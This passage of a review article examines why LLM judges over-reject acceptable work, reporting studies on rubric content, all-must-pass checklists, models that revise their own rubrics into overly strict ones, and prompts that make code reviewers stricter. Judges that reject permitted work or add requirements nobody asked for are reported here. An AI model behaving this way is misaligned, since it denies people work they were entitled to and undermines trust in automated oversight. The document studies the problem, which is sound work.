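Some disagreements arise because the judge applies the wording of a criterion while people apply its purpose. The fire-safety judge, told to check that answers were "sufficiently comprehensive", could reject a correct but underspecified answer that a person would accept. Both verdicts are defensible, because the answer lacks detail that the criterion asks for but may still give the person who asked everything they need.

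Reading a rubric literally doesn't always make a judge strict. If the rubric's only criterion is that an answer contain no false claims about a drug, a literal judge should pass an answer that never mentions the drug, though most people would fail it.

When either verdict is reasonable, forcing a choice can make a judge look stricter than people even if it isn't. For example, people and a judge might agree that 20 of 100 outputs could go either way. If the people, when forced to choose, accept 16 of them and the judge accepts 4, the acceptance gap is −12 points even though they understand every output identically. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues prove that yes-or-no labels can't reveal this, even if raters make no mistakes. They recommend letting raters select every verdict they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. The final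 version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges picked by the usual forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those picked using the fuller ratings.

### Settling who was right

Experts can find out which side erred by re-examining the outputs on which the judge and the original raters disagreed. They should not know who gave which verdict, and they should be able to answer that both verdicts are defensible. They should also examine a sample of outputs on which the judge and raters agreed, to catch errors that both made.

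*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) followed much of this design when it compared a judge called JEV with GPT-6 Astra. A human annotator who couldn't see the benchmark's labels reviewed the items that either judge had apparently got wrong, plus a control sample. The annotator could use reference works, calculators and code, but no LLM assistant. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges, the two judges disagreed on 69 items. The final human verdict matched GPT-6's on 57 of them and JEV's on one.

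Human review sometimes supports the stricter verdict in nearly every disputed case. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reviewed 530 responses from AI tutors on which two LLM judges had disagreed, and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. It also checked 100 cases on which the judges had agreed, and overturned 10 passes. But the reviewers had designed the benchmark themselves, and teachers might have set a different threshold for sycophancy.

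Adjudication can change the error rates considerably. Judge A, the invented judge from earlier, rejected 21 of the 70 outputs that people accepted. If experts relabeled 9 of those 21 as unacceptable and changed no other labels, there would be 61 acceptable outputs, of which the judge rejected 12. Its false rejection rate would fall from 30% to 20%, and its acceptance gap would shrink from −18 points to −9.

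In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), researchers looking for factual errors in medical text sent 834 sections to adjudication. They sent 402 of these because the first annotators disagreed with each other, and another 389 only because GPT-5 disagreed with at least one annotator. Using the judge to look for missed errors therefore nearly doubled the adjudication work.

### Is a strict judge at least a safe one?

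Shen, and Singh and colleagues, both defend a strict judge by arguing that it makes their results conservative. If a judge errs only by rejecting good work, the true pass rate must be at least as high as the reported one.

For a single system, this can be correct. With g for the true share of acceptable outputs, the judge's acceptance rate is no higher than g as long as

g ≥ false acceptance rate / (false acceptance rate + false rejection rate).

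If the judge makes no false acceptances, the condition always holds. With a false acceptance rate of 3% and a false rejection rate of 30%, it holds for any system that gets at least 9% of its outputs right. With the rough estimates for GPT-5 on database queries (17% and 39%), the system must get at least 30% right. The error rates measured when people checked the judge must also apply to the outputs it grades later. There were signs that they didn't for Shen's judge when it went from grading merge tools to grading language models.

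However, a lower bound for each of two systems doesn't give a lower bound on the difference between them. If the judge is equally strict with both systems and makes no false acceptances, it will rank them correctly but understate the gap. If it is stricter with one of them, it can rank them in the wrong order.

The rejection rates from *CulturalRiddles* are far enough apart to reverse a ranking. Suppose 80% of one system's answers are acceptable, and all of those are the expected answers. Another system has 85% acceptable answers, made up of 45% expected answers and 40% valid alternatives. A judge that rejects 5% of expected answers and 27% of valid alternatives, and accepts no wrong answers, would give the first system 76% and the second 72%, ranking the better system lower even though both scores are true lower bounds.

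A study of decompiled code shows how uneven strictness can make an improvement look larger than it is. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, but the result is hard to read because the original names and comments are gone. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 add descriptive names and comments to such code. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the raw and refined versions from 1 to 5, and a human volunteer who didn't know the study's hypotheses scored 20 of the same pairs.

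| Overall usefulness, average score | Raw code | Refined code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 3.00 | 4.25 | +1.25 |
| LLM judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | +3.45 |

The human and the LLM judge both found that refinement helped, but the improvement in the judge's scores was 2.8 times as large. Most of the discrepancy comes from the raw code, which the judge scored 1.70 points lower than the human did. It scored the refined code half a point higher. Anyone who assumed the judge was uniformly conservative would conclude that the true improvement was at least the judge's 3.45 points.

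The judge may have been right about the raw code. The only human rater had no experience of reverse engineering, and gave exactly the same score only 25% of the time when re-rating four of the pairs. Asjad concludes that at least one of the two is wrong about the raw code, and treats the size of the improvement as contested. The judge and the rater seem to have weighted the code's qualities differently. The judge gave the raw code 3.15 for structure, not far below the human's 3.65, but the missing names and comments seem to have dominated its overall score. Experienced reverse engineers could say which weighting is better.

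Researchers who want to compare systems should therefore have people label outputs from each one and report the judge's error rates for each system. Sometimes an easier check is to rank the systems using only the items that can be graded without the judge. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an LLM judge helped grade machine-written references and was stricter than a human annotator, failing mismatched entry types that the human counted as partial matches. But exact or normalised text matching could settle 94.1% of the fields without the judge, and ranking the models on those fields alone gave the same order.

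## How much of the strictness is written into the rubric?

Suppose a rubric requires every security report to recommend a fix. A judge that applies it correctly will reject accurate reports that don't recommend one, and people who would have accepted those reports will find the judge too strict. Replacing the judge wouldn't help. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how much strictness comes from the rubric by keeping the outputs fixed and varying the rubric and the judge separately.

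### Same judge, same reports, different rubrics

The researchers invented 12 cloud-computing environments and wrote an inventory of each. Every environment had two security problems that a report needed to mention and several minor ones it could leave out. In one, a folder of payroll files was open to the public, and the logging that would have shown who read them was off. Each environment had two correct reports and four with one planted flaw each: a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem attributed to the wrong resource, or an exaggerated impact. That made 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 unless otherwise stated, received the inventory, the report and a rubric.

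The main comparison was between six yes/no checks per environment that the researchers wrote by hand and twelve that Claude Opus 5.5 generated from the inventory alone. Under the all-must-pass rule, a report that failed any check was rejected. The table gives the share of correct reports that the judge accepted.

| How the judge applied the rubric | Hand-written checks | Generated checks |
|---|---|---|
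| Yes/no checklist | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| Same checks as one paragraph, single verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each check scored 1 to 5, all must reach 4 | 95.8% | 8.3% |
| Yes/no checklist, range over three judge models | 95.8–100% | 0–4.2% |

With Sonnet as the judge, both rubrics caught every flawed report in all three formats. Changing the content of the checks raised the false rejection rate from about 4% to about 96%, while changing the format or the judge moved it by a few percentage points.

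Nearly all the generated checks that failed correct reports required something the task didn't. In the payroll environment, for example, one check required a recommendation to turn off public access. Opus's prompt may have contributed, because it described the reports as covering "missing controls" and required exactly twelve checks per environment, but never said that recommendations and minor problems were optional. People who ask a model for a rubric probably often leave out similar details, so the result is still a useful warning.

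The hand-written rubric also had an advantage, because the people who wrote it knew which flaws they had planted. The researchers later added three reports per environment and judged them against inventories that contained one extra weakness. The larger set had 36 correct reports and 72 flawed ones. Twelve of the flawed reports were copies of earlier correct ones, now incomplete because they didn't mention the extra weakness, and the hand-written rubric accepted all twelve.

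The rubric's length mattered much less than its content. With two, four and six hand-written checks, the judge caught 52%, 74% and 100% of the flawed reports and accepted 95.8% of the correct ones each time. With only the four most important generated checks, it rejected 79% of the correct reports.

With no rubric, only a request to pass or fail the report, all three judges (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) accepted every correct report. Sonnet also accepted all of the reports with a missed problem, Haiku 83% and Opus 75%.

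In one condition, the judges scored reports from 1 to 5 on groundedness, completeness and actionability, and a report passed only with top marks. Haiku accepted 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. The scale didn't define what a complete report should contain, so the result depended on how readily each model gave a 5. Lowering the threshold let flawed reports through. Sonnet accepted none of the reports that missed a problem at a threshold of 5, but 58% at 4 and 96% at 3.

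So the choice of judge model seems to matter little when the checks are specific and a great deal when the judge has to decide the standard. Even the finding about specific checks rests on three models from one company, and DeepSeek and Claude made opposite errors on the financial questions described earlier.

### Why long checklists reject good work

The all-must-pass rule makes small errors add up quickly. If check i passes a share pᵢ of the good outputs, and the checks make their mistakes independently, the share of good outputs that pass all k checks is

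p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of good outputs (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten, even though no check looks bad on its own. For 95% to pass, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of good outputs.

The true figure depends on whether the checks fail the same outputs. If all ten fail the same 5%, 95% of good outputs pass, but if each fails a different 5%, only 50% do. Asgari and colleagues multiplied the checks' pass rates within each environment and came within 2 points of the observed result for all 12 rubric versions they tried. This is weaker evidence that the checks fail independently than it seems, because when one check fails every correct report in an environment, the predicted and observed rates are both zero, whatever the other checks' results.

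A repeat of the experiment used two datasets with human labels. SummEdits supplied 146 summaries of chats and meetings, half of them consistent with the original conversation. RAGTruth supplied 160 responses that models had written from source texts. Human annotators had found no unsupported claims in half of these responses. For each dataset, Opus wrote ten general checks, ordered by importance.

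| Rubric | SummEdits, false rejections | SummEdits, false acceptances | RAGTruth, false rejections | RAGTruth, false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, pass or fail only | 8.9% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| First 3 checks | 13.7% | 22.6% | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| First 6 checks | 20.5% | 19.2% | 44.4% | 3.8% |
| All 10 checks | 23.3% | 16.4% | 58.8% | 5.0% |

On RAGTruth, the judge accepted 81% of the faithful responses when it only gave a verdict and 41% when it applied ten checks. With the checks, the share of unfaithful responses it caught rose by 7 percentage points. By the earlier signal-detection formulas, the criterion rose from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the judge became stricter, and d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.4. If the equal-width assumption is roughly right, the fall in d′ means the long checklist also made the judge worse at telling faithful responses from unfaithful ones.

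The judge failed more than half of the 40 faithful answers to questions on one check, which rules out conclusions that go beyond what the source directly supports. In one case, the question was why Oracle has two chief executives, and the source passages reported that the founder had stepped down and named two successors. A model answered that Oracle has two because the founder stepped down. The annotators accepted this answer, but the judge failed it for going beyond the source.

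Some of the other rejections may have been right. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to find RAGTruth labels that looked wrong, and two of them then reviewed each one. They found 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels had marked. The actual false rejection rate of the ten checks is therefore probably below 59%.

When the judge read the same ten RAGTruth checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it accepted 75% of the faithful responses. The format of the checks had made almost no difference in the security task. This is probably because a report with no recommendations clearly fails a check that requires them, whereas a small inference in an answer is a borderline failure that a judge can overlook when it weighs all the checks together.

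A team that looked only at accuracy could easily miss all this. People often validate judges on outputs with planted errors, so most of the test set is flawed. In the larger security set, a generated rubric with about eight checks per environment accepted 5.6% of the correct reports and caught 98.6% of the flawed ones. On a test set that is 90% flawed, its accuracy would be (0.9 × 0.986) + (0.1 × 0.056), or 89%. The hand-written rubric, which accepted 97% of the correct reports and caught 83% of the flawed ones, would score 85%. On a balanced set, the generated rubric would score 52%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

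### Tracing rejections to single checks

If a rubric rejects too much, its owner needs to know which checks to remove. Counting how often each check fails an output isn't enough, because several checks may fail the same output. Asgari and colleagues illustrate their alternative with four checks and five outputs.

| Output | Human label | Failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject | A |
| 2 | Reject | A, B |
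| 3 | Reject | B, C, D |
| 4 | Accept | D |
| 5 | Accept | None |

They divide responsibility for each rejection equally among the checks that the output failed. This equal split is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a check's contribution over every possible order of adding the checks to the rubric. Adding the first failed check turns the verdict into a rejection, and each failed check is equally likely to be first.

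Check A gets credit for 1.5 of the three correct rejections: all of output 1 and half of output 2. B gets 0.83, and C and D get 0.33 each, but D alone caused the false rejection of output 4. Deleting D would fix that error without losing a correct rejection, because B and C also reject output 3. Deleting A would let output 1 through, since no other check rejects it. The scores need recalculating after each deletion because the checks overlap. For example, either B or C can be deleted safely, but if both were deleted, only D would reject output 3.

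A popular way to relax a checklist is to accept outputs that fail at most one check. In the example, this rule would correctly accept output 4 but wrongly accept output 1. In the larger security set, it raised the share of correct reports that the generated rubric accepted from 5.6% to 69.4%. Three rounds of rewording the checks had not changed that share.

Asgari and colleagues don't report how many more flawed reports the relaxed rubric accepted, but their other results allow a rough estimate. The twelve incomplete reports were copies of correct ones with a weakness left out, and the generated checks didn't mention that weakness, so the relaxed rubric would presumably accept about 69% of these too, or roughly 8 of the 72 flawed reports. Most other flawed reports probably still failed. If every report in an environment fails the same irrelevant check, allowing one failure cancels that check,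 and a report that fails another check because of a real flaw is still rejected. Deleting the irrelevant check would have the same effect and be easier to understand.

Accepting reports that fail only one check would do more damage with a better rubric. Opus revised the generated checks after seeing 36 labelled reports, and the new version caught all 72 flawed reports. But 24 of them failed only one check, so the rule would raise the false acceptance rate from zero to 33%. With ten independent checks that each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, the rule would raise acceptance of good outputs from 60% to 91%, but it would also accept about 63% of the bad outputs whose flaw only one check can detect.

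### When a model reviews its own rubric

A rubric can become much stricter when a model revises it by looking for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues had models do this for four rounds without human labels. The original hand-written rubric accepted 97% of correct reports. After the revisions, the rate fell to 6% and 11% in two runs with Opus, 6% with Haiku and 64% with Sonnet. Opus had increased the number of checks requiring recommendations from 1 to 13 across the 12 environments.

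The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for flaws "that no check would catch", which invites new requirements. But reviews also made one rubric too lenient. The version based on labelled reports had a check for any other real weakness in the inventory, and it caught all twelve incomplete reports. Opus removed this check from nearly every environment, calling it "vague" in one case, and the rubric then caught only three of the twelve in one run and one in the other.

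Across all 12 revision runs, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught at least one flawed report that every other check missed, and only 2 had contributed to a false rejection.

A reviewing model can compare the rubric only with its own idea of a good report. In another experiment, the researchers had the model write test reports, decide which should pass, and revise the rubric whenever a judge disagreed. The judge agreed with the model on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, yet under the rubric, still only 5.6% of the reports that were actually correct passed. The model had included recommendations in its "good" test reports, so the tests could not show that recommendations were optional.

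Human labels provided information that the rubrics lacked. One revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised acceptance of correct reports from 5.6% to over 80%, and the judge still caught every error it had caught before. On RAGTruth, a revision based on 48 labelled responses raised acceptance of other faithful responses from 43% to 71%, but one round of review without labels lowered it to 46%. That review had removed an exemption for small errors in peripheral details, although the labels had shown that such errors were acceptable.

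Restricting models to deleting or merging checks was much safer. It did no harm on the security task, but on SummEdits it lowered acceptance of consistent summaries by 8 points, because merging produced longer checks.

The most reliable safeguard was to review changes one at a time. This review blocked the deletion of any check that was the only one to catch some flawed output, blocked the addition of any check that rejected a good output, and protected any check that came from a person or from labels. With these rules, 9 of 10 revision runs on the security task stayed within 5 points of where they started. Protecting human-derived checks matters because a check for a rare flaw looks useless if the labelled set has no example of that flaw.

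### Do judges follow the rubric?

A rubric's content can determine how strict a judge is only if the judge follows it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, often didn't. They sampled 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians write the criteria for each answer, and had a language model reverse the meaning of a criterion. Qwen then judged the same answer against both versions. Its verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answer and 32.2% when Llama had.

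Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were rejections. For Gemma's answers, the judge marked both the criterion and its opposite as failed 824 times and both as met 8 times. An answer can fail both if, for example, the criterion requires the correct dose, the reversed one requires an incorrect dose, and the answer gives no dose. But this judge may also have been rejecting by default, in which case much of its strictness didn't come from the content of the criteria.

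A second test suggests that it was simply a poor judge. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and generated one answer meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. From their counts, the judge accepted 59% of the first kind and 40% of the second, a d′ of only about 0.5. They argue that model capacity isn't the problem, but they didn't test a stronger judge.

Stronger models judge clear criteria much more accurately than weaker ones. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had 18 models check 2,458 outputs against single human-written criteria. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the output met and on those it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the logs of coding agents, close to the human annotators' 94.5% and 90.5%. Llama-3.1-8B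 scored 51.6% on the research reports, about the same as guessing. The newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1%, so size wasn't the whole explanation. Peng and colleagues had removed subjective and ambiguous criteria, so these results are for criteria that people could apply consistently.

Judges also change their verdicts when a rubric is explicitly made stricter or more lenient. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave five models a strict and a lenient version of the same safety policy. The strict version prohibited "any violation", for instance, while the lenient one prohibited only "clear and significant violations". Switching to the lenient version changed between 32% and 71% of each model's verdicts. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from unsafe to safe.

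Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning sometimes changed the judges' verdicts. For DeepSeek-V3.2, moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the identical prompt. Weng and colleagues say judges react with "comparable strength" to real and cosmetic changes, which seems too harsh because the real change had several times the effect. The most capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after a cosmetic rewrite than after a rerun.

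Other studies find that the way a rubric is presented affects judges' scoring. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered the levels of rating scales but kept their definitions, and found that the numbers themselves influenced judges' scores. That may be one reason why a pass mark of 5 gave such different results with Haiku and Opus. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rubric edits that looked natural, preserved the criteria and passed standard validation could still reduce judges' accuracy in a target domain by up to 27.9%.

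A judge can also interpret a criterion correctly and still give the wrong verdict. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer consisting only of questions should fail, then marked the criterion as met. Reversing a criterion often produces a negative one like this, so similar mistakes might account for some of the unchanged verdicts in the reversal study.

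Han and Kim's main experiment tested whether clearer wording brings judges closer to people. Five models judged news summaries from SummEval, which experts had rated. The researchers found the rubric clauses on which the models disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify them without seeing any human labels. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Editing the same number of other clauses instead gave an alpha of 0.572, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' correlation with the experts barely changed, going from 0.501 to 0.494. On HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the study's criteria for an effect.

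The judges evidently followed the new wording on SummEval, because they became more consistent with one another. But they didn't converge on the experts' reading, which nobody had given to Opus. These figures are correlations, so they don't measure whether the judges became stricter or more lenient. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, and the original annotation instructions or a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

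## What else makes a judge reject acceptable work?

A judge can reject acceptable work even when its rubric makes no unnecessary demands. A response's topic can mislead the judge, as with the audio-model refusals, and example verdicts in the prompt can shift its threshold. In experiments, judges also became stricter when they had to explain and fix what they rejected, or when they read a detailed account of how another model checked its own work. The judge's training may matter too, but the evidence for this is mostly about preferences.

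### Asking for explanations and fixes

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested whether more elaborate instructions make a code reviewer more accurate. They used 737 pairs of short Python programs from three public benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Each pair had one correct and one buggy program for the same written requirement. Five models read each program without running it and decided whether it met the requirement.

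One prompt wanted only a yes or no. Another also wanted a short explanation. The "full" prompt told the model that if its answer was no, it should explain the problem and supply corrected code. These were the results on HumanEval:

| Model | False rejections, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | False acceptances, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
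|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

Every model was stricter with the full prompt than with the verdict-only prompt on all three benchmarks. The increase in false rejections ranged from 4 points (Claude on MBPP) to 52 points (GPT-4o on MBPP, from 35.9% to 87.9%). Adding only a request for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, but it made Mistral more lenient on every benchmark.

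Most of the change seems to be in the threshold. Four of the models accepted some buggy HumanEval programs under both the verdict-only and the full prompt, so their d′ and criterion can be estimated under each prompt. The full prompt raised their criterion by roughly 0.2 to 0.7, while d′ changed by less than 0.3 in either direction.

Since the programs and models stayed the same, this is good experimental evidence that the prompt affects strictness. The reason is less certain. Jin and Chen think that requests for explanations and fixes push models towards finding fault, but acknowledge that such requests may also imply a stricter standard of review. The full prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. If the models answered in that order, writing the explanation can't have caused the rejections, so the request itself must have affected the verdicts.

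Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave. Of these, 48% were based on a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input on which it would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and 12% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

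The reasons the models gave may not be what caused the rejections. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of those it rejected the program while explaining that the code was fine. When Gemini contradicted itself, it usually accepted a program while describing defects in it.

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen built a filter that uses the judge's proposed fix as evidence. When the judge rejects a program, the filter runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generated. The filter accepts the program if the two behave identically, because the fix was unnecessary, or if the original passes and the fix fails. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands, and if both fail, the judge gets up to two more attempts.

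The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. No model's false acceptance rate rose by more than 2.5 points. However, the filter needs good tests, and many teams would use an LLM reviewer because they don't have them.

### Does the effect hold for newer models?

All five of those models are now old; GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The newer models were much less strict, and the full prompt raised their false rejection rate by fewer percentage points. The proportional increase was similar, with the full prompt producing 1.37 times the verdict-only rate, compared with 1.45 times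 in the original study.

Farrag also found serious problems with the benchmark labels. The MBPP test code defined its checks but never ran them, so all 533 supposedly correct programs passed, as did 252 buggy ones. The 533 pairs covered only 91 distinct tasks, so a reviewer could lose marks several times for rejecting the same faulty program. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. The task's own example gave 4 for an input of 5, but 4! is 24, which isn't divisible by 5.

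Farrag removed programs that failed stronger tests, didn't compile or couldn't be tested, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. The resulting set had 424 programs labeled correct and 612 labeled buggy. Further checks showed that 79 of those labeled correct failed on valid inputs. Correcting the labels greatly reduced the measured strictness.

| Models and labels | False rejections, verdict only | With explanation and fix |
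|---|---|---|
| Five older models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, after the audit | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, after further corrections | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The bottom row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, and also counted programs as defective if they failed only at a numeric limit. If 29 such programs count as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%. Either way, the full prompt raises false rejections by a few percentage points, compared with 19 in the original study.

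Some of the rejections that the original study counted as false were therefore probably correct. A model that claims a logic or boundary error may be accurately describing a defect that the benchmark missed. Farrag's systematic check of rejected programs newly confirmed a defect in 39 cases. In 29 of them, one of the models that rejected the program had already identified the defect.

The faulty labels also affect the evidence for the filter. With the newer models, the filter reversed only 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs (32%). In 82 of the rejections it left standing, the original program and the fix gave different outputs for some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 cases. Of those, it supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's in only 2, so the filter was often right not to reverse the rejection. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections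 (52%) of programs that Farrag hadn't found to be defective.

The full prompt made the newer models stricter but barely improved detection. They accepted 0.8% of buggy programs with it, compared with 1.0% with the verdict-only prompt. Developers benefit instead from the proposed fixes, which passed the tests 93% of the time when a model correctly rejected a buggy program. Farrag estimates that for 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, the full prompt produces about two extra false rejections and nine working fixes. An automated pipeline that uses only the verdict would still get the extra false rejections but wouldn't benefit from the fixes.

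The effect varied between models. GPT-6 Luna was the strictest when giving only a verdict, rejecting 24.8% of the audited correct programs, but its rejection rate rose by only 2.6 points with the full prompt. The rate rose by 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but 1.9 for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, and by 8.3 points for Qwen 3.8 Flash but 2.1 for the stronger Qwen 3.7 Plus. These results suggest that more capable judges are generally less sensitive to the prompt, though two pairs of models are too few to establish it.

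Letting a judge run code didn't obviously help. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, rejected 18.2% of the audited correct HumanEval programs, compared with an average of 8.8% for the six models without tools. It executed commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version. Such a test can show that the correction works, but not that the original program was broken. Some of Codex's rejections may have been justified, since the audited labels still contained errors.

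Current models still reject correct code, even when the correctness labels are reliable. Farrag cites *RTLReview-Bench* (Mahmud, 2026), in which 12 current models reviewed hardware designs that simulations had confirmed were correct. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of these designs, depending on the model.

### Claims that the judge can't confirm

AI agents often deliver an answer together with a description of how they reached it. In the restaurant experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that more detailed descriptions made the judges stricter rather than more trusting.

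The experiment had 19 tasks. In one, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The judge saw four candidates with their price levels, seven excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. Whenever the recommendation broke a requirement, the judge could see the evidence.

The assistant gave either no account of its checking or one of three versions. The concise version listed four steps, and in the detailed one the assistant went through the requirements and declared each satisfied. The longest added a claim to have re-examined one particular requirement, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation broke that requirement. Separately, some excerpts named the restaurant they described and others didn't. Five judges gave 4,551 usable verdicts across these conditions.

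Three of the judges became much stricter. The table shows their false rejection rates.

| Judge | Unlabelled reviews, no account | Unlabelled reviews, longest account | Labelled reviews, no account | Labelled reviews, longest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The judges still caught nearly every planted error, and 98% of the time they correctly named the requirement that the recommendation broke, so they weren't rejecting everything indiscriminately. With unlabelled reviews, the criterion rose from 1.29 to 2.05 for Qwen and from 0.61 to 1.29 for Gemma (with acceptance as the positive class).

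Labelling the reviews reduced false rejections from 592 to 342. Without labels, a judge couldn't tell which of the four restaurants a complaint about prices referred to, and it had been told to verify claims against the evidence, so it had some reason to object. Judges gave this reason for around 60% of the false rejections without labels and for none of those with labels.

Even with labelled reviews, longer accounts led to more false rejections. In about half of these rejections, the judge's stated reason was that no review confirmed a particular requirement, and a longer account contains more statements to confirm. In most of the others, the judge cited evidence that it wrongly counted against the restaurant. Two language models classified the reasons, and human annotators mostly agreed with the 103 classifications they checked (kappa between 0.71 and 0.76).

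The experiment shows directly that both the accounts and the missing labels increased false rejections. The idea that unconfirmed claims caused the increase is inferred from the judges' explanations of their verdicts. Chen and colleagues also argue that the claims of verification mattered more than the length of the account, because false rejections stopped rising between the detailed account and the longest one. That is weak evidence, since the longest account had only eight steps, compared with seven in the detailed one, and Qwen was already rejecting 98% of correct recommendations. A long account without claims of verification would have been a better test.

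The other two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. With unlabelled reviews, the false rejection rate rose from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7, but these increases are too small to distinguish from no effect with 19 tasks. With labelled reviews, neither showed a clear rise. Opus 5.5 was also less sensitive than Haiku 5.5 in the code experiment, but nobody has identified the reason. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 differ from the other three judges in developer, training and probably size.

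Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so a confidence threshold seems unlikely to correct its strictness. Gemma's scores were more useful, averaging 75.6 for wrongful rejections and 91.3 for rightful acceptances.

Chen and colleagues suggest hiding or summarising the assistant's account before the judge reads the answer. The condition with labelled reviews and no account roughly shows the effect of hiding it. False rejections fell to between 5% and 26% for the three affected judges, but the rates for MiniMax and Qwen were still high. The experiment shows that the models rejected correct work, but it can't show how much stricter they were than human reviewers because no people judged the same recommendations.

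### Checking a rule alone or with others

A judge can also be stricter when it checks fewer rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues gave judges a single rule to check, then a larger set of rules that contained it. The judges sometimes found a violation when checking the rule alone but none when checking the whole set. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and the problem grew with the size of the set for every model tested.

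In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without recommending a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when it judged the same response against OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which includes that rule.

This may help explain why it mattered so much whether the RAGTruth rubric was written as separate checks or as a single paragraph. So a long list of requirements can make a judge stricter if it has to give a verdict on each one, and more lenient if it considers them all together.

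The comparison is experimental because the response and the rule stay the same, but it doesn't establish which verdict is wrong. In the melatonin example, the stricter verdict looks right, so a team that switched to whole-set judging might get fewer rejections only because the judge misses violations.

### Safety training and character

Training models to refuse harmful requests may affect how they judge other models' refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, examined 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one or call a tie. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both now old, judged the same pairs.

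A separate classifier identified refusals and the reasons for them. Ethical refusals cite harm, legality or morality, while technical refusals cite a limitation, such as having no access to current news. The table shows how often each kind won, lost or tied.

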